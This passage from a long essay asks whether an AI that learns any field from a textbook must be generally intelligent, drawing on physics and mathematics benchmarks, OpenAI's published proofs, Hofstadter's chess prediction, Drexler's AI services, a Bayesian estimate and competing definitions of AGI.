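The GPT-5 scores come from Zhu and colleagues, and the Gemini 3 Pro score from The Decoder. The two scores dated only 2026 are from Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, which describes a program that organises a model's work on a problem. The newest score is from Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by an independent testing company. The Hugging Face program raised the score of another model, Kimi K2.6, from 8% to 21.4%. As with Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors, the software around a model can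 greatly affect its performance.

CritPt tests reasoning much better than a textbook exercise does, but it leaves out a good part of choosing a model. It states the symbols, conventions, units and constraints so that answers can be marked, whereas the physicist with the drifting probe has to decide for herself whether sunlight matters. CritPt also does not test the supposition, because pre-training has already covered the field, as with medicine.

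A score of 35.7% may soon rise. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*) and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

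The two scores come from different versions of the test. The launch set had 50 problems, and Epoch's revised set of June 2026 had 43, after a review that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also funded the benchmark, and this funding became public only after one of its models set a record on it, as The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reports. Neither the revision nor the funding comes close to explaining a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

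CritPt has a revised version too, and flawed problems in the original may be lowering scores. But two months after a model had saturated Epoch's hardest FrontierMath problems, the best score on the original CritPt was still close to a third. Strength in mathematics doesn't seem to transfer fully even to theoretical physics, the neighbouring field where one would most expect it to.

### Claims of new results

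Unlike a benchmark problem, a research question has no answer that somebody already knows, so it matters who picked the question and who checked the result.

In theoretical physics, Hugging Face points to OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.2 Pro, running inside additional software, had helped to find certain amplitudes for gluons and gravitons. Physicists use amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. Gluons carry the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and gravitons are the hypothetical carriers of gravity. This help is evidence that the model is a useful collaborator, but it doesn't show that the model can do theoretical physics by itself.

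There are many more claims in mathematics. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems they chose. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. These figures are informative because they include the failures.

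OpenAI moved on to complete proofs. In August 2026, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that a model had produced the arguments while people helped prepare the manuscripts. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that in September the company credited GPT-6 Astra with solving or making substantial progress on decades-old problems. That month, OpenAI also claimed to have settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions.

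On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

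A few prominent results did not follow the usual procedure. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture and a theorem about the Riemann zeta function. A person edited the write-up of the zeta function theorem.

So people formulated the problems, and OpenAI decided which ones to try and which answers to publish. Choosing a question worth three hours of work is a large part of research, and this release doesn't test it.

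Checking has only begun. OpenAI consulted an outside panel of mathematicians on how to publish the work. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the panel confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that the panel has not endorsed them. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), which gives that figure, points out that Lean can't establish whether a result is new or important. Someone also has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians were asking about.

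Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The company warns that the results without a Lean version may contain errors. Outsiders can't repeat the work because OpenAI has released neither the model nor the prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that until people can replicate the results, claims about solving problems in one attempt with a single agent should count as unverified. His doubt is about how the proofs were produced. A proof that passes in Lean is valid however much help the model had, but judging the model requires knowing how much help that was.

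If most of these results hold up, machines can now find new mathematics on questions that people give them. That goes well beyond passing exams, but it is not the same as finding new physics, even when the mathematics concerns fluids or statistical physics. For example, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations can establish how their solutions behave, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the equations describe a particular liquid.

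### Laboratory work

There is little evidence here about experimental physics, because none of these tests required a model to run an experiment. CritPt includes experimental problems, but as Zhu and colleagues note, they can't require a language model to operate equipment, so the questions are about designing or interpreting experiments. Newer tests give models more independence, but all the work is still done on a computer. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) covers theoretical problems. FrontierPhysics, another test that Artificial Analysis runs, has agents review the literature, run simulations or analyses, and submit a manuscript.

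Much of an experimenter's skill goes into finding out why the apparatus isn't working properly. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. They later traced the anomaly largely to a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Theory could not have located the cable, and textbooks on neutrinos don't cover such faults. The closest experimental evidence is the trial in which biology novices worked with language models, but people did all the hands-on work in that trial.

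### Checkable answers in physics and medicine

Besides not requiring patients, theoretical physics and mathematics have another advantage over medicine, which is that computers can mark many of their answers. A number or formula is easy to mark, and the proof assistant Lean can check some proofs. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. If a computer can mark the answers, a model can practise on enormous numbers of problems without a human grader.

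Ordinary written proofs are harder to check. OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was difficult to establish without expert review. The mathematician Terence Tao had pointed to the same obstacle in June 2025, when he doubted that AI would soon solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems in real time. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said. A month later, OpenAI reported a gold-medal score by an experimental model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

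OpenAI described the model as a general reasoner that it had not trained specifically for the Olympiad. If so, training on easily marked problems may produce skills that carry over to problems that are harder to mark, although an Olympiad proof can still be judged right or wrong from the text alone. The Decoder notes that the company did not disclose the details, including how far the method transfers to other sciences.

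Treatment decisions are much harder to mark. If the breathless man improves after three weeks, the drug may have worked or he may have recovered on his own. If he gets worse, nobody knows how he would have done on a different drug. Even the diagnosis may stay unconfirmed, as it did for about half the patients in the AMIE study.

Differences in marking fit the results in medicine fairly well. Models do best on licensing questions and published cases, which have agreed answers, and worse at interviewing people and controlling costs. Other explanations are possible, such as missing information or poor instructions. But mathematics and theoretical physics are the fields where this kind of training works best, so success in them is weak evidence that a model can learn *any* field from a textbook, including cardiology and contract law.

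A model could practise medicine on any number of simulated patients, and its answers could be checked because the patients' diseases would be known. But in Bean and colleagues' study, simulated users did better than the real people. If the simulated patients resembled those users, the model might become very good only at treating people who explain themselves clearly.

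## The objection from failures of imagination

Most people who accept the breadth premise do so because they can't think of a collection of field-specific methods that would let a system learn any field from its textbook. The main objection to the textbook-reading argument is that this is a poor reason. Failing to think of such a collection is evidence that none exists only if the person would probably have thought of one had it existed.

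Sometimes that condition holds. An electrician who has tested every circuit in a house and found no fault has good reason to think there isn't one, because she knows what faults look like and has checked everywhere one could be. Nobody can search all possible computer programs this way. People looking for a method to do a task also tend to start from how humans do it, and human methods are a small part of the possibilities.

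In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "philosophers' syndrome" for mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity. He criticised Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never left a black-and-white room. Most people feel sure that Mary would learn something new on first seeing red. Dennett replied that they have only imagined someone who knows a great deal, which is much easier than imagining someone who knows every physical fact. The breadth premise is also a claim about what is impossible, and people who find it obvious have usually pictured only a few kinds of narrow system.

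### Hofstadter's prediction about chess

The best-known example comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he listed ten questions about AI with his guesses at the answers. One question was whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. Hofstadter guessed not. He wrote that a program might one day beat anyone at chess, but it would be a program "of general intelligence", and it might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

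*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Melanie Mitchell's account of Hofstadter's reason for this, from her 2019 book on AI. In the mid-1970s the best chess programs played like good amateurs and chose moves by looking ahead through enormous numbers of possible continuations. Hofstadter's friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had written about experiments in which human experts relied instead on quickly recognising patterns. Hearst convinced Hofstadter that a program would never reach the level of the best humans without a general ability to perceive patterns and abstract concepts.

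The experiments showed how people play chess well, but Hearst and Hofstadter concluded that anything that plays well must do it the same way. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match by examining about 200 million positions a second on specialised chips. Both men already knew about this method but had failed to imagine how good it would become on much faster machines.

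In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reconsidered Hofstadter's prediction after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their first match in 1996. Davis points out that the program could produce extraordinarily good moves but could not explain what checkmate is or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. He considered the prediction disproved, but thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out where Deep Blue was weak and exploited it, which Deep Blue could not do to him. Davis added that this kind of abstraction would still matter even if a later program won, as one did the following year.

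Hofstadter gave up his view of chess but kept his high opinion of human intelligence. When Deep Blue won the opening game in 1996, he told a reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now thought a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Later he wrote that we had learned from Deep Blue that chess is more mechanical than we had realised. At a meeting with Google engineers in 2014, he said he had been "dead wrong".

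His prediction about music also came into doubt. Mitchell quotes him as saying he would have staked his life on it. But a program called EMI learned to compose in the style of Chopin. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, a pianist played the audience one of EMI's mazurkas and a little-known one by Chopin, and many of the music faculty thought EMI's was the one by Chopin.

Hofstadter reasonably concluded that chess needs less thought than he had supposed, since Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. But someone who concludes after every success that the task needed less thought than they had supposed cannot count any performance as evidence of intelligence.

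### What happened to AI-complete tasks

AI researchers call a task AI-complete if they believe that only a system with general intelligence could do it. The term imitates "NP-complete", which describes a class of problems in computer science. Computer scientists have proved that a fast method for solving any one of these problems would yield a fast method for all the others. Nobody has proved anything like this about AI-complete tasks, and often the only evidence that a task is AI-complete is that nobody can see how to do it without general intelligence.

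In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds the toy box he has been looking for. Human readers know that toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens, so they take the pen to be a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same. He thought it would need something like a universal encyclopedia, and that supplying one was a fanciful idea.

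Machine translation became useful without an encyclopedia. In 2016 Google began to use neural networks that had learned from huge numbers of translated sentences, and people relied on them for web pages, menus and emails. These networks could only translate, and they still made mistakes of roughly the kind Bar-Hillel had in mind. In 2018 Hofstadter tried Google's service on an English passage about a couple who own two of everything: his car and her car, his towels and her towels. The French version lost the contrast, because the French words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned rather than the owner. A good human translator would have noticed and reworded it.

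Today's language models usually handle both examples, but they can also do many other things, so their success doesn't show that a narrow system would have been enough. Whether translation needs general intelligence depends on how good the translation has to be, just as the plausibility of the textbook-reading argument depends on what "competent" means.

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schemas in 2011 as a test that would be hard to pass with simple tricks. One of them is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so it seemed that a program would have to know something about objects and containers to get both right. In the first competition, in 2016, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly. By 2019, several language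 models with extra training on this kind of problem had scored above 90%.

Contamination may explain part of that, since many schemas were on the web, but later models also did well on large collections of new ones. Davis had helped Levesque develop the test and later co-wrote an account of its defeat. Nobody regarded the winning models of 2019 as generally intelligent, and some could not hold a conversation. They had learned enough from text about objects such as trophies and suitcases to choose the right noun.

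### Alexander's and Armstrong's versions

The blogger Scott Alexander has made the objection several times. *On self-aware AI* (2021) quotes a passage in which he says that computers without self-awareness can already win at chess, Go and StarCraft, and bets that they can do whatever else people think requires it. In a 2022 post, excerpted on the archive page *Douglas Hofstadter*, he applied the point to general intelligence. He wrote that over several decades people had repeatedly been surprised by how much AIs could do without it. Deep Blue could not even play checkers. By 2022 some AIs could switch between chess and poetry, but even that struck him as more like a clever parlour trick than real intelligence.

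In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), Alexander offers three explanations for the pattern. It may be unexpectedly easy to imitate intelligence without having it, as ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, did. People may be too proud to ever call a machine intelligent. Or intelligence may always consist of parts that don't look intelligent, such as search and statistics, so any mechanism seems like a trick once we understand it. He accepts all three but suspects the last is the most important.

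If so, the objection is weaker. Finding search or pattern matching behind a performance would not show that the system is narrow, because brains presumably also work by steps that are not themselves intelligent. Deep Blue was narrow because it could only play chess, and it would have been just as narrow if nobody had known how it worked.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). People had been thinking about AI in terms of general intelligence since the field began in 1956, but they had produced chess programs without understanding, a program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and cars that could drive but do little else. Armstrong argued that we should therefore be less confident that general intelligence is feasible, or that it is the best way to perform well in a particular field.

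He illustrated this with an invented example in which each AI has a score for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its overall power is the product of the three. Designs scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised design is the most powerful, even though multiplication penalises its low scores. In the example, merging two such specialists with different strengths yields only (21, 21, 5), or 2,205, which is less than either had alone.

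The commenter Wei Dai pointed to humans as counterevidence. People became chemical engineers and programmers before evolution produced a species specialised for either job. This would be strange if building a general learner and letting it specialise were a bad way to get good performance. Armstrong doubted that evolution was a good guide to AI, but the example is close to the textbook-reading argument, since medical schools also turn general learners into specialists.

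### One task or any field

A defender of the breadth premise can reply that chess, *Jeopardy!* and the Winograd schemas were all single tasks that engineers knew about in advance, so the engineers could spend years looking for a method that suited each one. Their success doesn't suggest that anyone could do the same for every field.

This reply removes much of the support that the objection draws from chess. Translation is a harder case for the defender. A text can be about anything, so a translator seems to need knowledge of everything, yet one narrow method produced usable translations on almost any subject. The defender has to add that producing usable translations falls short of competence.

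The philosopher Ned Block described an extremely narrow machine that would still behave intelligently. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), he supposed that programmers had written down every sensible conversation possible in, say, an hour. When a judge types something, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins the same way and replies with the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but all the intelligence on display would belong to its programmers. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

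A similar table could in principle satisfy the supposition by listing every possible textbook, every series of events that might follow in the clinic or laboratory, and a competent response to each. If the breadth premise is about what is logically possible, Block's machine refutes it.

But nobody could build the table, because it would need too many entries. Suppose a judge types only 100 words and has ten sensible choices for each. The table would need an entry for each of 10^100 possible inputs, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. With ten choices per word, there are 10^200,000 possible textbooks of 200,000 words. A machine that fits in a building has to produce its responses from something vastly smaller than the table, which it can do only by exploiting regularities in the material.

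The defender can therefore limit the breadth premise to systems that someone could build. That rules out the table, but many possibilities remain between a table and a general intelligence. The orbit model that Vafa and colleagues studied was far smaller than a list of all possible orbits, yet it still seems to have relied on different rules of thumb for different parts of its data.

### When sceptics fail to imagine

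The objection applies equally to people who doubt machines. In 2022 Hofstadter published examples of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answering absurd questions as if they made sense. Asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge, the model gave a date. According to the archive page *Douglas Hofstadter*, a LessWrong user then showed that GPT-3 could point out silly questions if asked to. Hofstadter had shown what the model did by default but had not considered that a sentence of instructions might change it.

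A year later he was much less dismissive. In a 2023 interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he would never have thought deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. Commenters replied that the model does loop in a sense, because it adds each word it produces to its input before producing the next. Hofstadter also said the human mind was less mysterious and complex than he had imagined when he wrote his book.

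In 1979 Hofstadter could not imagine a program playing great chess without general intelligence, so he overestimated what a chess program would need. For decades he also could not imagine anything like thinking in a network as simple as a language model's, so he underestimated what language models could become. "I can't imagine how predicting text could amount to understanding physics" is no better as an argument than "I can't imagine how a narrow system could learn physics from a textbook."

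*Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom observes that great chess might have seemed to require abstract concepts and flexible plans, but a special-purpose algorithm was enough. He then speculates that general reasoning might also depend on a surprisingly simple algorithm. If it does, researchers could stumble on general intelligence while people are still dismissing their methods as tricks.

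We also cannot correct for bad intuitions by always assuming that tasks are easier than they look. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, board games proved easy for AI despite seeming intellectually demanding, while identifying objects, which had seemed easy, proved hard.

### Drexler's specialised services

The objection would be stronger with a concrete design for a collection of narrow systems that could learn any field. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) comes closest to providing one. Drexler imagines a large set of AI services that each perform some kind of task, such as translating or designing. Some automate AI research, so the set eventually includes a service that develops new services.

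Alexander's 2019 *Book Review* of the report compares this with physical machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, whereas engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each outperforms the body at its task. By this logic, nobody would have a reason to build one AI that both translates and plays Go. Seven years later, this looks like another failure of imagination. Companies now build single models that translate, write programs and answer medical questions, because training on one large body of text improves all of these skills at once.

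The design can still help test the breadth premise. Suppose someone gives Drexler's services a cardiology textbook. The development service reads it and works out what the job requires. It finds that services for taking a history and calculating doses already exist, builds and tests one for interpreting heart scans, and connects them. If all goes well, the services can then treat the breathless man, although no single service is a cardiologist.

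Drexler would call the whole system general. His report is subtitled *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, and he presents the services as a model of flexible, general intelligence. He disagrees with people who expect general intelligence to come as a single agent with its own goals, but the conclusion of the textbook-reading argument is not about agents.

The development service example doesn't refute the breadth premise either, because the service has to handle whatever book arrives and so isn't a field-specific method. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggested something similar, a "skill acquisition module" that would not be generally intelligent by itself but could generate specialised modules for particular domains. If human engineers did the development instead, they would be the ones who had learned cardiology.

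One could still object that the whole isn't intelligent because its parts don't work together well enough. Commenters on Armstrong's post noted that there are good methods for combining several programs' predictions about the same question, but not for combining answers to different questions. Someone planning a voyage like Columbus's has to decide how much time to spend courting royal patrons, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, and each decision affects the others. In the clinic, one service might recommend a risky scan while another reports that the patient is frightened and likely to leave. Something other than a specialist in scans or in conversation has to weigh these against each other.

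Alexander raises a related problem in his review. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people seem to manage them with common sense from thousands of other domains. Drexler agrees that such tasks may need broad knowledge, reasoning across domains and learning during the task, but says a system with these abilities could still be a service. Such a service would have most of what people mean by general intelligence, and the remaining disagreement is about whether it would also have goals.

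Alexander ends the review by admitting that he had not thought of Drexler's position when he read Bostrom's book in 2014. He calls this "a mistake of creativity" and worries about what else he might be missing.

### How much should success persuade us?

Success at learning any field from a textbook is still evidence of general intelligence despite past failures of imagination, but those failures change how strong the evidence is. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the size of the change.

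Suppose that a system has just learned cardiology from a book and practised it competently. Before the test, we gave it a probability of 0.1 of being general and 0.9 of being narrow. We also thought that a general system would have a 0.9 chance of success. The remaining number is the chance that a narrow system would succeed, which we can call *q*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the system is general is now

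(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *q*).

Among 1,000 such systems, 100 would be general and 900 narrow, and about 90 of the general ones would succeed. If *q* is 0.01, nine narrow systems would also succeed, so the proportion of successful systems that are general would be 90 out of 99, or about 0.91. If *q* is 0.3, 270 narrow systems would succeed, and the proportion would fall to 90 out of 360, or 0.25.

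The objection is that failing to think of a narrow method doesn't justify putting *q* near 0.01, because *q* should also include the chance that a method exists which nobody has thought of. Chess and the Winograd schemas suggest that this chance is not tiny. These examples aren't enough to estimate it, partly because people remember the predictions that failed and forget the tasks that narrow systems never mastered.

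Testing the system in more fields helps only if the results are at least partly independent. The table assumes that a general system has a 0.9 chance of passing the whole test, whether it covers one field or five.

| What the system has done | Chance that a narrow system would do it | Probability that the system is general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded in one field, with *q* at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
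| Succeeded in one field, with *q* at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Succeeded in five fields, if a narrow system's successes are independent | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| Succeeded in five fields, if each success makes the next 80% likely | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Succeeded in five fields, if a narrow system passes all or none | 0.3 | 0.25 |

If a narrow system has a 0.3 chance of success in each of five fields and its successes are independent, its chance of succeeding in all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.002. If its successes are perfectly correlated, a system that succeeds in cardiology will also succeed in the other four fields, so those successes add no evidence that it is general.

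A language model's scores in different fields are likely to be substantially correlated. Its pre-training text covers cardiology, solid-state physics, soil science and contract law, so if it does well in one familiar field because it has already read a lot about it, it will probably do well in the others for the same reason. Textbooks in different fields also share a format, in which they define terms, work through examples and end chapters with questions that the chapter answers. A program that matches the wording of a question to the wording of a passage, which was enough for Aristo's question about infections, can therefore pick up marks in every subject. This makes high scores on fifty examinations much weaker evidence than fifty independent successes would be.

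An examiner can reduce the correlation by choosing fields that differ from one another and from anything in the training text, and by asking for different kinds of work. The uneven results on CL-bench give some reason to think this would work. A shortcut for applying legal provisions may not help with electron measurements, or with a patient who leaves out information.

A shared shortcut is a plausible explanation of good marks in familiar subjects. But if one method carried a system through several invented fields, with practical work in each and no changes by its engineers, the sceptic could no longer use correlation to argue that the system is narrow. Even if the successes were correlated because they all came from the same method, a method that works in any new field is not field-specific.

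## What "general intelligence" must mean for the conclusion to follow

A system that learned several new fields from textbooks and then practised all of them well would be hard to call narrow. Whether it would be generally intelligent depends on the meaning of the term, which people use in at least four ways. The table is based on a demanding version of the supposition, in which the fields are new to the system, it must become competent in practice, and it gets supervised practice as well as the textbook.

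| Meaning of "general intelligence" | Would a system that satisfies the supposition have it? |
| --- | --- |
| Competence at a broad range of tasks now | Only after reading widely, and only if it retains each field |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Yes, if we limit how much material and practice it may use |
| A human-like profile of abilities | Not necessarily |
| Autonomous pursuit of goals | Yes, if the goals may come from someone else |

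### Breadth of present competence

In February 2026 Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They use a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California San Diego, they look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each. They don't expect a machine to be perfect or to master every subject, since no person meets that standard.

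Chen and colleagues grade the evidence by how demanding it is. At the lowest level, a system can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins olympiad gold medals and solves PhD-level problems in several domains. At the superhuman level, which few people ever reach, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judge that leading language models already meet the first two levels, and conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

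Even if Chen is right, this kind of breadth is different from the ability to learn any field from a textbook. A model can get its breadth from pre-training and still learn badly from a new book, as the CL-bench results suggest. A system that could learn any field might also have no breadth yet. Before reading its first textbook, it would be like a bright school-leaver, who can't treat patients or run a laboratory.

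A system that can learn any field from a textbook could gain broad competence by reading one book after another, but only if learning soil science, say, didn't make it forget cardiology. A system that forgot each field when it started the next could still learn any field, but it would never be broadly competent. This is a realistic possibility, since fine-tuning easily wipes out older abilities.

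### Efficiency in learning new skills

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, proposed a definition that fits the definition premise better. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as defining a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The measure takes account of what the system started with, how much experience it used, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience to the new tasks.

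The supposition doesn't limit how much text or practice the system can use. A system that needed billions of words of generated text and a million simulated patients to learn cardiology might end up as good as a cardiologist, but by Chollet's definition it would be a poor learner. We can fix this by limiting the system to roughly what a human trainee gets, which is a few books and some years of supervised practice. Chollet's definition is also a reason to require fields that are new to the system, since it discounts whatever the system already knew.

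How fast a system learns matters to the textbook-reading argument, because the argument is about the next field the system will learn. Chen and colleagues deny that slow learning shows a lack of intelligence. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous, they say that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took a year. They are right about the chess, but if both now took up Go, most of us would bet on the one who had needed only a year.

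Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also think generality is about learning. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on those routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, find a way around a traffic jam, or even design the streets of another town.

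In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, written in mid-2025, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that GPT-5 is more like Alice. It can recite from more textbooks than a child can, but it has plausibly memorised a vast number of shallow patterns where the child uses fewer, deeper ones. They accept that the answer to their title question could be yes or no, depending on what one means. The orbit model that Vafa and colleagues studied gives their guess some support, although that model was small and wasn't trained on text. We could tell Alice from Beth by sending them both somewhere new. If Alice kept finding unfamiliar addresses as easily as Beth, we would have little reason to keep saying that she had only memorised routes. A textbook from an invented field would test a model in a similar way.

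Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the word "general". They argue that humans are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player, is good at chess only by human standards, and a modest program can beat him. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem that no single learning method works best for every problem. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and can also fill gaps in what we can do. They claim that one advantage of defining intelligence by learning is that it can be measured by speed of adaptation, whereas a definition based on what a system can do needs an ever-growing list of tests.

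They report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to succeed in every possible environment. The reply seems right for textbooks, because most of the problems covered by the theorem have no regularities to learn, while people write textbooks about fields where they have found some. In any case, changing the word barely weakens the textbook-reading argument. A system that satisfied the supposition might not be superhuman, because it would only have to match ordinary practitioners, but it would be adaptable across a very wide range of work.

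### A human-like profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The paper takes ten areas from the theory, including general knowledge, reasoning, hearing and speed, weights them equally, and counts a system as AGI if it scores 100%.

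GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, which includes things like recalling the ending of a story it read the day before.

A system could be able to learn any field from a textbook and still score well below 100%. Some of the tests involve keeping a musical beat, reacting quickly to a signal or drawing circles with a mouse, and a cardiologist who was bad at all three could still be a good cardiologist. The strictest reading of "any" would require some of these abilities, since there are textbooks on musical ear training. A system with full marks might also be unable to learn some fields from a textbook, because Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised professional know-how and motor skills.

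Many people would also fail a test like this. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents mastery across all the areas and takes more than a college degree. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares systems with a sample of people on ten faculties, and one possible result is that a system beats the median person on every one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do that. They are related, so the proportion is higher, but it can't be more than half, because half of people are below the median on any one faculty.

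The profile still matters. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that an extreme weakness in one area usually causes a person serious trouble, so a high average can be misleading. A system with full marks in nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' areas and none for memory storage would score 90%, but it could not remember any patient from one day to the next.

Developers can use a very long context to make up for this missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on work that accumulates over days or weeks. If they are wrong, the supposition doesn't require human-like memory storage.

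*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the systems tested in 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard because their abilities are so uneven. Chen and colleagues also compare machines with people, but they credit a system for what it does well and forgive gaps they consider inessential, much as we don't think less of humans for being unable to control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

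### The oracle that acts only when asked

A system that masters any textbook in a day but acts only when someone asks it a question would still count as intelligent for Chen and colleagues. They say that intelligence does not require autonomy, and they compare current language models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when people consult it.

Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, finds this much too hasty. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue them adaptively. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their published reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus likewise object that language models lack persistent goals and rely on people to formulate tasks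 and correct the results.

The objection is correct about an oracle that answers one question at a time. Suppose that it has read the cardiology textbook and a nurse consults it about the man who gets breathless on the stairs. It recommends a drug. Three weeks later the drug has not helped, but the oracle will not find this out unless the nurse thinks to ask. Noticing when something needs attention is part of a cardiologist's job, and here the nurse is doing it. This oracle has only exam competence, though at a very high level, so it doesn't satisfy the supposition.

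Suppose the nurse can say "look after this patient" once, and the system then arranges the tests, checks on the man and changes the treatment. It still acts only when asked, but it forms smaller goals of its own, such as finding out why his ankles have swollen. It has practical competence and all the autonomy needed for it.

It lacks a reason of its own to take up medicine. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and must come from outside the system that pursues it. Natural selection gave us goals such as comfort, status and the well-being of people we love. If goals from outside don't count against human intelligence, it's hard to see why they should count against a machine's.

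Some definitions require more. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The system that looks after patients might be autonomous enough to meet this definition, but it would still fail because it is only as good as an ordinary cardiologist, not better.

### The system that can't cope with an unfamiliar kitchen

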